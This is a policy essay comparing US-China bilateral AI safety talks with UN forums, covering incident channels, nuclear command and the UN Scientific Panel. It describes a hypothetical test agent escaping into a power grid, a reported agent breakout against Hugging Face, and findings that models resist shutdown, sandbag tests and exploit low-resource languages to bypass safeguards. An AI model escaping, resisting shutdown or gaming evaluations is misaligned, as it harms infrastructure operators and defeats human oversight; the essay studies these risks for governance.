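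Speed is another reason for direct talks. The UN's scientific panel on AI reports once a year, and its Global Dialogue met for two days in July, but an accident could begin and end in an afternoon. Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, is especially worried about drones and underwater vehicles. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), he warns that once such a machine makes a threatening move, its operators may have too little time to intervene. He wants the two countries to work urgently towards a ban on combining nuclear weapons with autonomous systems, and to open special channels for incidents involving unmanned craft. He also asks them to coordinate more in multilateral forums.

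A scientific panel is not meant to handle emergencies. The UN can act quickly when it has to, and the Security Council can meet within a day. But someone will still have to reach the people who can explain what went wrong, and they will be at a company in California or Hangzhou.

Technical exchange also needs some privacy. To compare tests for biological misuse properly, experts have to discuss the dangerous questions they ask a model and which answers would really help someone make a weapon. Describing how a safeguard failed comes close to explaining how to defeat it. Even within China, CAICT publishes its test results without naming the models. Xiao adds that researchers need to be able to disagree openly without fearing that a good-faith discussion will make their next visa harder to get, so she suggests online platforms or meetings in third countries.

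A small forum of this kind already exists. Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, CISS, and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks since October 2019 and produced three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* At the latest round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 people worked on the vocabulary of "loss of control", on how to rank AI risks, and on misuse by non-state actors, CISS (2026) reported. Participants were still settling definitions after more than six years. That is slow, but shared definitions matter because the two governments may one day have to describe the same accident to each other quickly. Xiao evidently expects complaints about the pace, because a podcast she hosted in May, CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), spent several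 minutes on whether Track 2 is "merely talking".

Talks can stay confidential without being limited to two countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is part of the UN system and has members around the world, keeps the details of its nuclear inspections confidential. A UN body for AI could in principle do the same, though it would have to earn the trust of companies that keep their methods secret even from each other. The need for confidentiality is a good reason for experts to meet privately rather than in the General Assembly, but a weaker reason to include only Chinese and Americans.

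The danger of misreading an accident is more specific to the two countries. In August, Xiao listed possible triggers: a false warning, a mistaken classification, or an unintended cyber action. If a Chinese AI agent damaged a Brazilian port's computers, Brazil would be angry and want compensation, but it would probably not suspect the start of a war. Beijing and Washington each prepare for war with the other, so either might mistake the same accident for an attack.

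This reasoning supports a direct line between any two rivals whose systems might stray into each other's networks. India and Pakistan fear each other too, as do the United States and Russia. China and the United States come first because they build most of the systems that could stray in this way.

### Forty-eight hours in a power grid

An invented case shows what a direct line to Washington might change. Suppose an American company is testing how well a new AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, can find weaknesses in computer networks. Someone setting up the test mistakenly leaves the agent connected to the internet. The agent finds a maintenance password that a contractor has posted online and uses it to enter a power company's network in eastern China.

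Within three hours, engineers there notice an unknown user reading the settings of several substations, though the power is still on. They lock the account and alert CNCERT, China's national cybersecurity emergency team, whose analysts trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia. The analysts cannot yet tell an escaped test from an intelligence service preparing to cut the power in a future war, since a careful spy would also read the settings first and change nothing.

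Suppose the two governments have named contact points. By the sixth hour, the Chinese officer has sent an American counterpart the times, the server addresses and the name of the compromised account, but has withheld the network's layout. The American officer doesn't know what the intruder is, and asks the server company who rented the machines. The officer then calls the developer, which finds the test in its logs and stops it around the twentieth hour. The reply to Beijing lists every machine the agent touched and every password it took.

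Chinese engineers can check for themselves whether the intrusions stopped at the stated time and whether the list matches their own records. A spy agency could arrange both, so the reply does not prove that the intrusions were accidental. But after 48 hours the engineers know where to look for anything the agent left behind, and Chinese leaders have a reason to wait before retaliating.

Suppose instead that the governments have left AI to the UN and have no such arrangement. The next Global Dialogue may be ten months away, so China asks for an emergency meeting of the Security Council. The American ambassador, who has heard nothing about any test, denies everything. China has now made a public accusation based on some server addresses, and would be embarrassed to withdraw it. Nobody has called the developer, so the agent keeps going. By the second evening it may have entered another power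 company's network, and Chinese officers who want to plant something in an American grid have a much stronger argument than they had the day before.

In May 2024 the UN launched a directory of national contact points for serious cyber incidents. An official can use it to look up whom to call abroad, which makes it more useful in an emergency than a Council meeting and suggests that a universal forum can play some part. But the call itself is a direct conversation between two governments, and it will go better if they have agreed in advance what they will tell each other.

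The two sides would have to agree on a good deal. After attending discussions of AI crises on the sidelines of the Munich conference, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan (2026) listed questions that remained open in *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*: who should lead the response, who should receive the report, how soon, and with what information. In the invented case, all of these questions are already answered. China has made a start at home. According to AI Safety in China, one of the country's standards bodies issued guidelines in September 2025 for classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents, though they do not explicitly deal with frontier risks.

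The invented timetable is probably also too optimistic. On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A foreign official who had called on the second day would have learned almost nothing. A line between governments helps in the first 48 hours only if developers can recognise their own runaway systems that quickly, and each government would have to require this of its companies beforehand.

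Xiao cites this incident as a sign that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly, because an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the agent. But anyone can download an open model, so Hugging Face needed no permission from Beijing or Washington to use it. The episode could equally support the case for making AI widely available.

Officials also have to be willing to answer calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A contact point staffed by technical officials might be easier to use, because answering a call there would concede less. Xiao proposes starting modestly, with designated contact points in the relevant agencies. She thinks these could grow into a fuller system for handling crises as the talks mature.

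### The agenda Beijing has not published

Xiao bases her plan for the talks on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report divides frontier risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks (broader harm to society).

She thinks the two governments are most likely to reach early agreement on preventing non-state actors from misusing AI, starting with cyberattacks and biology. They could name kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve special protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither will accept. They could also make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible and cooperate against fraud.

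For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare ways of testing models before release, grading their risks and reporting incidents. The group could also settle in advance some of the questions that the power-grid case raises.

The systemic risks she describes include harm to children and the effects of AI on jobs and education. She thinks these may be the least politically sensitive risks, and therefore the easiest place to show goodwill. She is probably right, but two governments under pressure to announce something could spend a year on child protection, which each can largely pursue at home, and leave the contact points for later.

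The Chinese government has published nothing so specific. Xiao's sharpest criticism of Beijing is that it has not publicly set out a clear agenda or objectives for the bilateral talks, and has therefore let the United States shape much of the international narrative and many of the proposed topics. She does not blame this neglect on China's work through the UN.

The public record up to then supports her view. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries should work together so that AI better serves human civilisation and the common well-being, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. It would be hard to plan a meeting around so general a statement. Bessent had said that the talks should stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Ambassador Xie's remark about checking the brakes suggested that Beijing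 had broader safety questions in mind, but it did not set out an agenda.

The choice of topic matters because the American one, criminals getting hold of powerful models, will soon lead to questions about open models, and the best-known of those are Chinese. Jiang found European and American scholars at Munich particularly anxious about them. He also admitted that some Chinese developers had released models without publishing any safety evaluation, which put people on the Chinese side at a disadvantage in the debate. If Washington chooses the subject, Chinese officials may spend the meeting defending their companies' releases and never get to the accidents that American laboratories have had.

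Beijing may have reasons not to publish an agenda for the talks. An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to a column that Jewish World Review republished. An official who believes that might prefer to hear what the Americans want before putting anything in writing. A published agenda would also give Washington specific requests to refuse or to grant in exchange for something else. And Chinese negotiators may well have had a private agenda, since Xiao complains only about the lack of a public one. But the same government has published a detailed thirteen-point plan for global AI governance, so its vagueness about bilateral talks does not seem to reflect a general habit of secrecy.

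The complaint is a little gentler in Chinese. In English, Xiao says that Beijing's silence leaves the United States to shape the story and many of the topics. The Chinese translation on her centre's website adds "to a certain extent". The centre marks the translation as for reference only, so the difference may be accidental. Still, the translation keeps the criticism for readers at home, which suggests she did not think it should be said only to foreigners.

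She also criticizes Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls. She thinks the main obstacles to progress are political, and asks both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. Less than three months later, Washington issued its new chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting.

### What supporters of the UN can answer

That timing makes it easy for supporters of the UN route to argue that the world's safety should not depend on a channel so exposed to political shifts in Washington. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official says that the Trump team at first dismissed AI safety entirely. Zhao Minghao of Fudan (2026), in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, says American AI policy has moved from managing risk to accelerating innovation, though he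 still favours a gradual dialogue in separate parts. Even if policy stayed the same, senior American officials would still turn over every four years, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out. It argues that an agreement between leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models and follow up on decisions.

American politics is only part of the problem. The same former official recalls that China was unreceptive when the Biden administration first raised the idea of talks, partly because it resented the export controls. In this account, Beijing changed its mind once it saw that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership and that it had little to lose.

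UN forums also face American opposition. The United States called the new scientific panel "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence", according to AI Safety in China. The panel can continue without American approval, which is an advantage over a bilateral meeting that ends when one side leaves. But it would still have no power over developers under American law.

Supporters can also point out that countries left out of the talks have no obligation to follow what the talks produce. In the power-grid case, suppose the agent had used servers in Malaysia. The developer's logs would record part of what it did, but the other records might be held by a Malaysian company that had made no commitment to either government. Similarly, if China and the United States agreed on a list of forbidden cyber activities, a government that had no part in writing the list could decline to enforce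 it, and criminals would soon learn to rent servers in that country.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report on this concern for the World Internet Conference, which China's main internet regulator organises. They warn of threats to human survival in terms similar to Xiao's, but they note that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border tests of frontier models and call for a wider arrangement centred on the UN, as AI Safety in China reported. Chinese experts who fear catastrophe therefore do not necessarily prefer a two-country channel, and some think that testing by a few countries will not protect the rest.

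How much the consent of third countries matters depends on the danger. It adds almost nothing if a Chinese officer needs to know whether an American system has malfunctioned. It matters more for stopping criminals and terrorists, who can work from third countries. Xiao sees the best chance of early agreement between the two governments on misuse by such people, though this is the problem they are least able to solve by themselves.

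## The case for using both routes, and in what order

Sun Chenghao and Cai Cuihong both propose dividing the work between bilateral talks and wider forums. Beijing and Washington would deal directly with a short list of dangers, such as AI in nuclear command and attacks on critical infrastructure, while forums open to other countries would handle general rules and access. Sun also wants the two countries to run joint UN projects on things like climate monitoring and disease forecasting, so the division is not strict. On military AI, he would mostly have the two governments go first and bring others in later. Cai does not say who should go first.

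### Sun's two directions

In November 2024, the Chinese and U.S. governments agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) proposes extending this understanding outwards and downwards.

Extending the principle outwards means first persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, then taking it to the UN, where China and the United States would jointly promote statements on nuclear weapons and military AI. Sun would also apply the principle to other strategic weapon systems with "high deterrence potential". He does not name these systems and leaves Track 2 experts to begin identifying them.

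Finding more supporters should be fairly easy. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have each already affirmed human control in their own words, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A common text would make it harder for any of them to reinterpret its promise later, but it would add little new restraint.

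Extending the 2024 statement downwards, to the systems that support a nuclear decision, is harder and probably matters more. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singaporean institute RSIS, points out that it covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement leaves out AI in the sensors, computers and communication links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. A president could make the final decision personally and still be acting on a false warning from a faulty AI system.

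Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear weapon systems unrealistic, and he thinks AI may have benefits there. He proposes that the two sides break these systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify what could go wrong at each one, and agree on red lines. He gives no examples, but the two sides might let AI sort satellite images while requiring a person to examine the original data before anyone reports a launch. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, likewise urges governments to go beyond keeping a "human in the loop" and investigate exactly how much control humans need.

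Sun's own caution makes this difficult. He expects little openness about nuclear weapons in the near term, and advises both governments to deepen their agreement on principles before starting substantive military talks. But they can hardly assess the risks step by step without discussing those steps. He suggests that scholars and retired officers hold that discussion, presumably because they can talk about a hypothetical command system without revealing a real one. The precedent is discouraging, because an earlier Track 2 dialogue warned that cyberattacks could become entangled with nuclear weapons, but according to Jiang (2026), its points did not enter the two countries' policies.

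The principle of human control has spread well beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone choosing a truck to attack, but the second might not. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi wanted AI to always remain under human control, but the account did not mention military operations. The two leaders seem to have widened the principle before their officials had worked out what it requires.

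### Cai's three conditions

In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) accepts that the United States and China will keep competing, and sets three conditions under which they can still cooperate: reciprocity, boundaries and openness.

Under reciprocity, each side would share what it asks the other to share. Cai lists incident reports, ways of classifying risks, methods of testing models, and techniques for detecting deepfakes. China could also support common terms and compatible formats for test results. But she rejects any arrangement in which one country writes the standards and the other submits to inspection. She would not let one government's test results count as an international standard, or let safety tests become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of a model's training data, core engineering details or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

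Her reason is practical. She says the United States leads in testing systems, cloud platforms and standards bodies, and increasingly uses this technical lead to shape rules. If Chinese developers had to pass American tests, their examiner would have an interest in their failing. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory would worry Washington for the same reason.

The refusal limits what each side can verify, however. Foreign experts can learn a good deal by questioning a model, but they might miss a hidden flaw that would show up in its weights or training data, so each government would have to take the other's word on some of the hardest questions. Incident reports suit Cai's condition better because the victim can check them without seeing the model, as in the power-grid case.

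Cai's second condition limits the subjects of the talks. She says the two governments could discuss cyberattacks, fraud, infrastructure, loss of control and red lines in nuclear command, but should not use AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people. Leaving open-source models unrestricted would be hard to reconcile with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Her wording would still let the two governments restrict a particular model they had found dangerous, but she does not say what evidence would justify doing so.

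The third condition is that governance stay open to other countries. She gives roles to the UN, two international standards bodies, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and says developing countries should participate in governance and benefit from it. But she does not say when they should join, so a government could meet this condition either by consulting a country such as Kenya before negotiating with Washington or by sending it the finished text.

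### Which forum goes first

If bilateral talks come first, the two governments agree on a precise text, try it out between themselves, and then invite others to adopt it. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, based on discussions among experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council, recommends a similar order. The five would issue joint declarations, then build broader cooperation and eventually reach a global agreement.

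The main advantage of starting with bilateral talks is that the governments that have to carry out the rules also write them. Two delegations can settle technical details much faster than 193 can. But they may get stuck on another dispute and never reach the multilateral stage. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that, according to four people who attended the 2024 talks in Geneva, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Six months after the meeting, Sun and Zhang (2024), writing in *AI* from the Chinese side, also found that official dialogue tends to stall on restrictions and sanctions. They suggested holding unofficial (Track 2) talks beforehand to clear up disagreements, and discussing specific scenarios to keep officials on the subject.

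If the process starts at the UN instead, the General Assembly adopts a principle, and China and the United States then negotiate how to apply it to their own developers and armed forces. Other countries can raise their concerns before the two powers have reached a deal they would be reluctant to reopen. Chinese officials may also find it easier to make concessions to a UN principle than to an American demand.

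The danger of the UN route is that the countries with the weapons or the AI models will stay out, as they did over nuclear command. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. China abstained, despite its support for the UN route, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

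These governments had affirmed human control in their own statements, so their votes do not show that they reject the principle. The Assembly had gone further, calling for human oversight of the whole command system, including any AI in it, and urging the nuclear powers to publish national policies to that effect (RSIS, 2026). Non-nuclear states had themselves tried to turn the principle into more specific commitments, but the countries that would have had to act did not support them.

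### What counts as a reportable incident

China and the United States left the details of their AI incident channel open in September 2026. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Two months later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

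If the two governments wrote the definition first, they would start with domestic incident reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country needs a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, the official handling the channel may have nothing to pass on.

They would then choose a threshold. On 20 September the Americans proposed a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Triolo suggested a more specific trigger, an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack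 that shuts down a hospital.

In the hypothetical power-grid case, an escaped agent reads the settings of several substations but changes nothing. Chan's threshold would not require a call because nobody has suffered serious harm. Triolo's would require one, and the American threshold would leave the decision to an official's judgement. China might mistake the intrusion for preparation for war, so waiting for damage would defeat much of the purpose of a call. But reporting every website an agent enters without permission would overwhelm the contact points with trivial cases. The two sides could instead report any unauthorised entry into listed kinds of infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals, and elsewhere report only harm above an agreed level.

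The two governments would also have to decide who reports. Bessent wants each side to warn about its own models, which is reasonable when a company runs the model on its own servers. But if a gang in a third country runs a Chinese open model on rented machines, the developer may know nothing about it, and the government where the machines are may be better able to warn others. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to report an attack it ordered, so the definition would mainly help with accidents and crime.

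After a year of exercises, Beijing and Washington could offer their text to other governments. Australia, which said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported, would want to know whether the text covered it. A definition limited to Chinese and American networks would not have entitled Australia to a warning. Extending it to "any affected country" would fix that, but would also spread details of security flaws more widely. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, so other governments might receive a less detailed notice than Beijing and Washington give each other.

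If the UN goes first, the definition starts from the needs of the affected country. The General Assembly could resolve that a government should promptly warn any country seriously affected by an AI system running on its territory. Universal forums have agreed on this kind of rule quickly before. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention requiring notice of accidents that could affect radiological safety in another state, without setting a numerical threshold.

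Negotiators would then hear other requests. A government whose hospitals rely on a foreign model might want to be told about a sudden loss of service, while another might ask to include cases where a benefits system wrongly refused thousands of people. Both harms are real, but they need responses at different speeds and from different officials. As the list grew, the negotiators might well settle for the word "serious". China and the United States would still have to decide what that meant for an AI agent in a substation, and then write reporting rules for their companies.

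Starting at the UN gives Australia an early claim to a warning but postpones the hard argument about thresholds. Starting with bilateral talks lets the two governments begin that argument at once, but Australia has to wait for its claim. The bilateral start seems better for this measure, because a promise to warn Australia does little good until American companies have to report their accidents. But the first draft should already promise a warning to any affected country, so that nobody has to renegotiate the whole agreement to add one.

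### A finished deal, or no commitment at all

Other governments may see such a text as a two-power deal that they are expected to ratify. Bessent gave them some reason to in May 2026, when he said the United States would put its own best practices and values on AI models and "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The article, by three research assistants at Cai's centre, interprets his remark as an attempt to make the bilateral talks a blueprint for rules elsewhere.

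Sun replies that he does not want a "G2", a world run by two powers. He argues that the two countries have special responsibilities because of their capabilities, and that no framework can be effective without them. He had also said in November 2025 that developing countries' participation depends on the major powers taking an active part, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI*. This is a good argument for including both countries, but a weaker one for letting them write the first draft. Cai's insistence on openness answers the complaint better, if other countries can change the text.

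The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that two rival powers can sometimes draft rules that other states will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. Other countries then secured a commitment from all parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, and most states eventually joined. India, however, still refuses to join a treaty it considers discriminatory.

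Using two routes could also let each government avoid commitment on both, as nuclear command already shows. The 2024 understanding does not cover AI inside the command systems, and neither the United States nor China voted for the General Assembly resolution that does. Washington can say it prefers to deal with Beijing directly, and Beijing can say it supports multilateral governance, while neither has promised the other or the UN anything about AI used within those systems, such as software that interprets radar signals.

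In China-US Focus' *AI Competition and Consensus* (2026), Sun supports embedding agreements between the two countries in multilateral frameworks. If they repeated a bilateral promise at the UN, other governments could hold them to it even after an American election. But this only helps once the two have promised something specific. The General Assembly put AI in nuclear command back on its agenda for the session that began in 2026, giving China and the United States a chance to present a joint text. To go further than the 2024 statement, they would have had to agree on at least one of the red lines Sun asks for.

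## What the UN route has produced for AI safety

The vote on AI in nuclear command was unusual, because the General Assembly adopted its main resolutions on AI in 2024 and 2025 without a vote and kept military uses out of them. Those resolutions amount to an appeal to help poorer countries, a scientific panel and an annual two-day meeting. The panel's scientists have described the dangers of frontier AI bluntly, but the resolutions do not require any government or company to test a model, report an accident or let outsiders check its claims.

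### The resolution China led

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, a resolution to narrow the gap in AI between and within countries. China led the resolution, and more than 140 countries sponsored it. The United States, which had led a more general AI resolution that March, supported the Chinese one. Ambassador Fu Cong thanked the Americans for their positive role, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

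Eleven of the resolution's fifteen operative paragraphs open with "encourages" or "calls upon". The Assembly asks richer countries to train people, share knowledge, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". That phrase probably made it easier for Washington to agree, because it leaves the United States free to refuse export licences for chips. On the same occasion, Fu criticised a ten-day-old US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

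The safety provisions are thin. In the preamble, governments stress that AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" throughout their life cycle, which includes testing, and recognise that designing or using AI without adequate safeguards could pose risks. In the operative part, they aim to minimise AI's risks and encourage one another to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI before using more of it. Their call for active measures against racism and algorithmic bias is more specific than anything they ask for on dangerous capabilities. No provision requires anyone to decide what a test should measure or what should happen when a model fails it.

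China had already called for a risk-based system of testing and assessment in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It may have left this out of the resolution because a text about training and access would attract more sponsors, and the resolution's 140 sponsors are a large number for any text.

In the resolution, the Assembly also supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation. Chinese officials use a similar phrase, but about governing AI.

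### China's own plan and the Group of Friends

In September 2024 China's Foreign Ministry launched a capacity-building action plan to carry out the resolution. Xu Peixi, who directs a centre on cyberspace governance at the Communication University of China, lists the plan's five long-term goals in an article published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan. The goals are to connect AI and digital infrastructure, apply AI across industries, train people, improve the security and diversity of data, and ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. Because this is a national plan, other governments don't have to accept the help.

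The word "controllable" could mean that a hospital can switch off a faulty program, or that a developer can stop an agent that resists shutdown. Training courses for officials would help a lot with the first but hardly at all with the second. Xu concludes from the plan that China sees the governance of civilian AI as part of infrastructure, skills and sustainable development, not only as risk regulation.

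China and Zambia then launched a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building in New York in December 2024. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal caucus of countries with a common interest. Its members can coordinate speeches and prepare drafts, but the group cannot adopt rules, even for its own members. The AI group gives China a regular audience for its proposals and gives countries such as Zambia a place to ask for computing power. Its members could also use it to prepare a joint position on testing or incident reporting, though those topics fit only loosely under capacity-building.

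### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the two newest bodies together. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the General Assembly adopted the text on 26 August 2025. The text places no duty on AI developers. Its strongest verb, "requires", applies to scientists seeking to join the Panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest.

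The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. China and the United States each have two, the most any country is allowed, so the countries that build nearly all frontier models hold a tenth of the seats. The members review existing research and publish one report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when they think them necessary. They have no power to test models or demand company records. Their reports must also be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that current tests are inadequate but cannot tell them to require better ones.

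The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Its seven topics are safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight, the compatibility of different countries' rules, skills, human rights, social effects and open-source models. The overall purpose set by the Assembly is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. Two ambassadors chair each meeting and write a summary, which governments do not have to approve line by line.

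In 2027, governments face the harder task of agreeing on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, through consultations that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Secretariat's existing resources and voluntary contributions fund both bodies.

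Negotiators broadened the exclusion of military AI between drafts. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) excluded it from the resolution. The next draft, dated 17 July, extended the exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept this wording. The Panel therefore cannot assess AI in missile warning systems. In a case like the escaped agent in the power grid, the Panel could study why the test went wrong, but not how a general might interpret the intrusion.

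### The Panel on frontier risks

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first findings on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue met. In its preliminary report (2026), the Panel warns that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory experiments, AI systems trying to avoid being shut down have violated their safety instructions. The members think the gap between fast-improving capabilities and slower risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio added that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

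Other scientists had given such warnings before, but not in a report from a body appointed by the General Assembly. Its members include two Chinese scientists, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, and others from Ethiopia, Brazil, Russia and the United States. The members affirm that they broadly agree with the findings, though none has to endorse every point. Even so, governments can no longer easily dismiss loss of control as a preoccupation of Western laboratories.

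The report is especially useful on testing. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft undergo independent assessment, and the members write that without something similar for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

The tests are also becoming less reliable. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or may recognise that it is being tested. If it can also deceive, it may deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, with or without instructions to do so. Agents are even harder to test because they carry out long tasks with tools, and several working together may collude or interfere with each other.

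The members describe several responses, including tests in realistic, changing environments and monitoring after release. Another is to examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but outside evaluators can do this for closed models only if developers give them deeper access. Cai's objection to intrusive audits would rule out giving other governments such access. The Panel refers to "trusted evaluation organizations" but doesn't say which organizations both Beijing and Washington would trust. Cai might find an independent body less objectionable than an American inspector, but neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has a mandate to take on that role.

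On incident reporting, the members point to a European Union law that will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and to databases kept by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All of these are outside the UN. The Panel's mandate makes it too slow for this work, even with briefs between annual reports. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face four days after the Geneva meeting ended.

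The report also helps answer two questions about access that Chinese officials have left open. One is how open models affect misuse. The members judge that developers of open models can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, while developers of closed models can do the most, though still not enough. They want this gap addressed as open models become capable enough to threaten national infrastructure. They do not say at what point a developer should keep a model closed.

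The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. This gives some support to the Chinese argument that including more countries makes AI safer, for both misuse and everyday failures. A criminal in London could type a request in one of these languages to get around a safeguard, so testing in them also protects people who do not speak them. Testing would help most if the frontier developers used the results to fix their models.

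### Geneva, July 2026

More than 3,000 people attended the first full Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The attendance in Geneva was an achievement given that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance, according to a UN count cited in the Panel's report.

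According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, Secretary-General Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. CADE lists a different set of recurring themes from the co-chairs' summary: AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, the rights of people, especially children, and international cooperation. The co-chairs also saw four areas of emerging convergence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces them, and the first two concern AI's promise for development, weighed alongside its risks, and persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills.

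Governments themselves seem to want this emphasis. Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire. The submissions are not a representative poll, but they suggest that China did not impose the development agenda on unwilling governments. They also suggest that a meeting of governments will tend to spend less time on safety than a meeting of scientists or campaigners would.

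Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said in UN News' *Africa* that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries leaves other countries with many questions. He added that developing countries worry most about being left behind for good. Bengio said in the same set of interviews that the world lacks the right governance tools, national or international.

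The safety discussion had modest aims. Finlay (2026) wrote beforehand, in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, that one measure of success would be a shared commitment to building scientific consensus. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the Dialogue's session on safe and trustworthy AI, compares today's policymakers to people regulating road safety without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. She therefore wanted to connect the Panel with an existing international network of government institutes that work on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. This would be useful work for the UN because more countries could then help decide what the tests measure, but the institutes would still do the testing and depend on developers for access.

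More detailed ideas came up elsewhere. In a session transcribed by the UN, one speaker asked for a minimum level of compatibility between countries' testing and incident reporting, which poorer countries could phase in. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy hosted a discussion of a possible Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. It started from a study of the United States, China, the European Union and five other countries, according to FES, a German political foundation. The study found some common ground on evaluating models before release, protecting the weights of frontier models and reporting incidents. These countries may therefore agree on more than they have so far written into a UN text.

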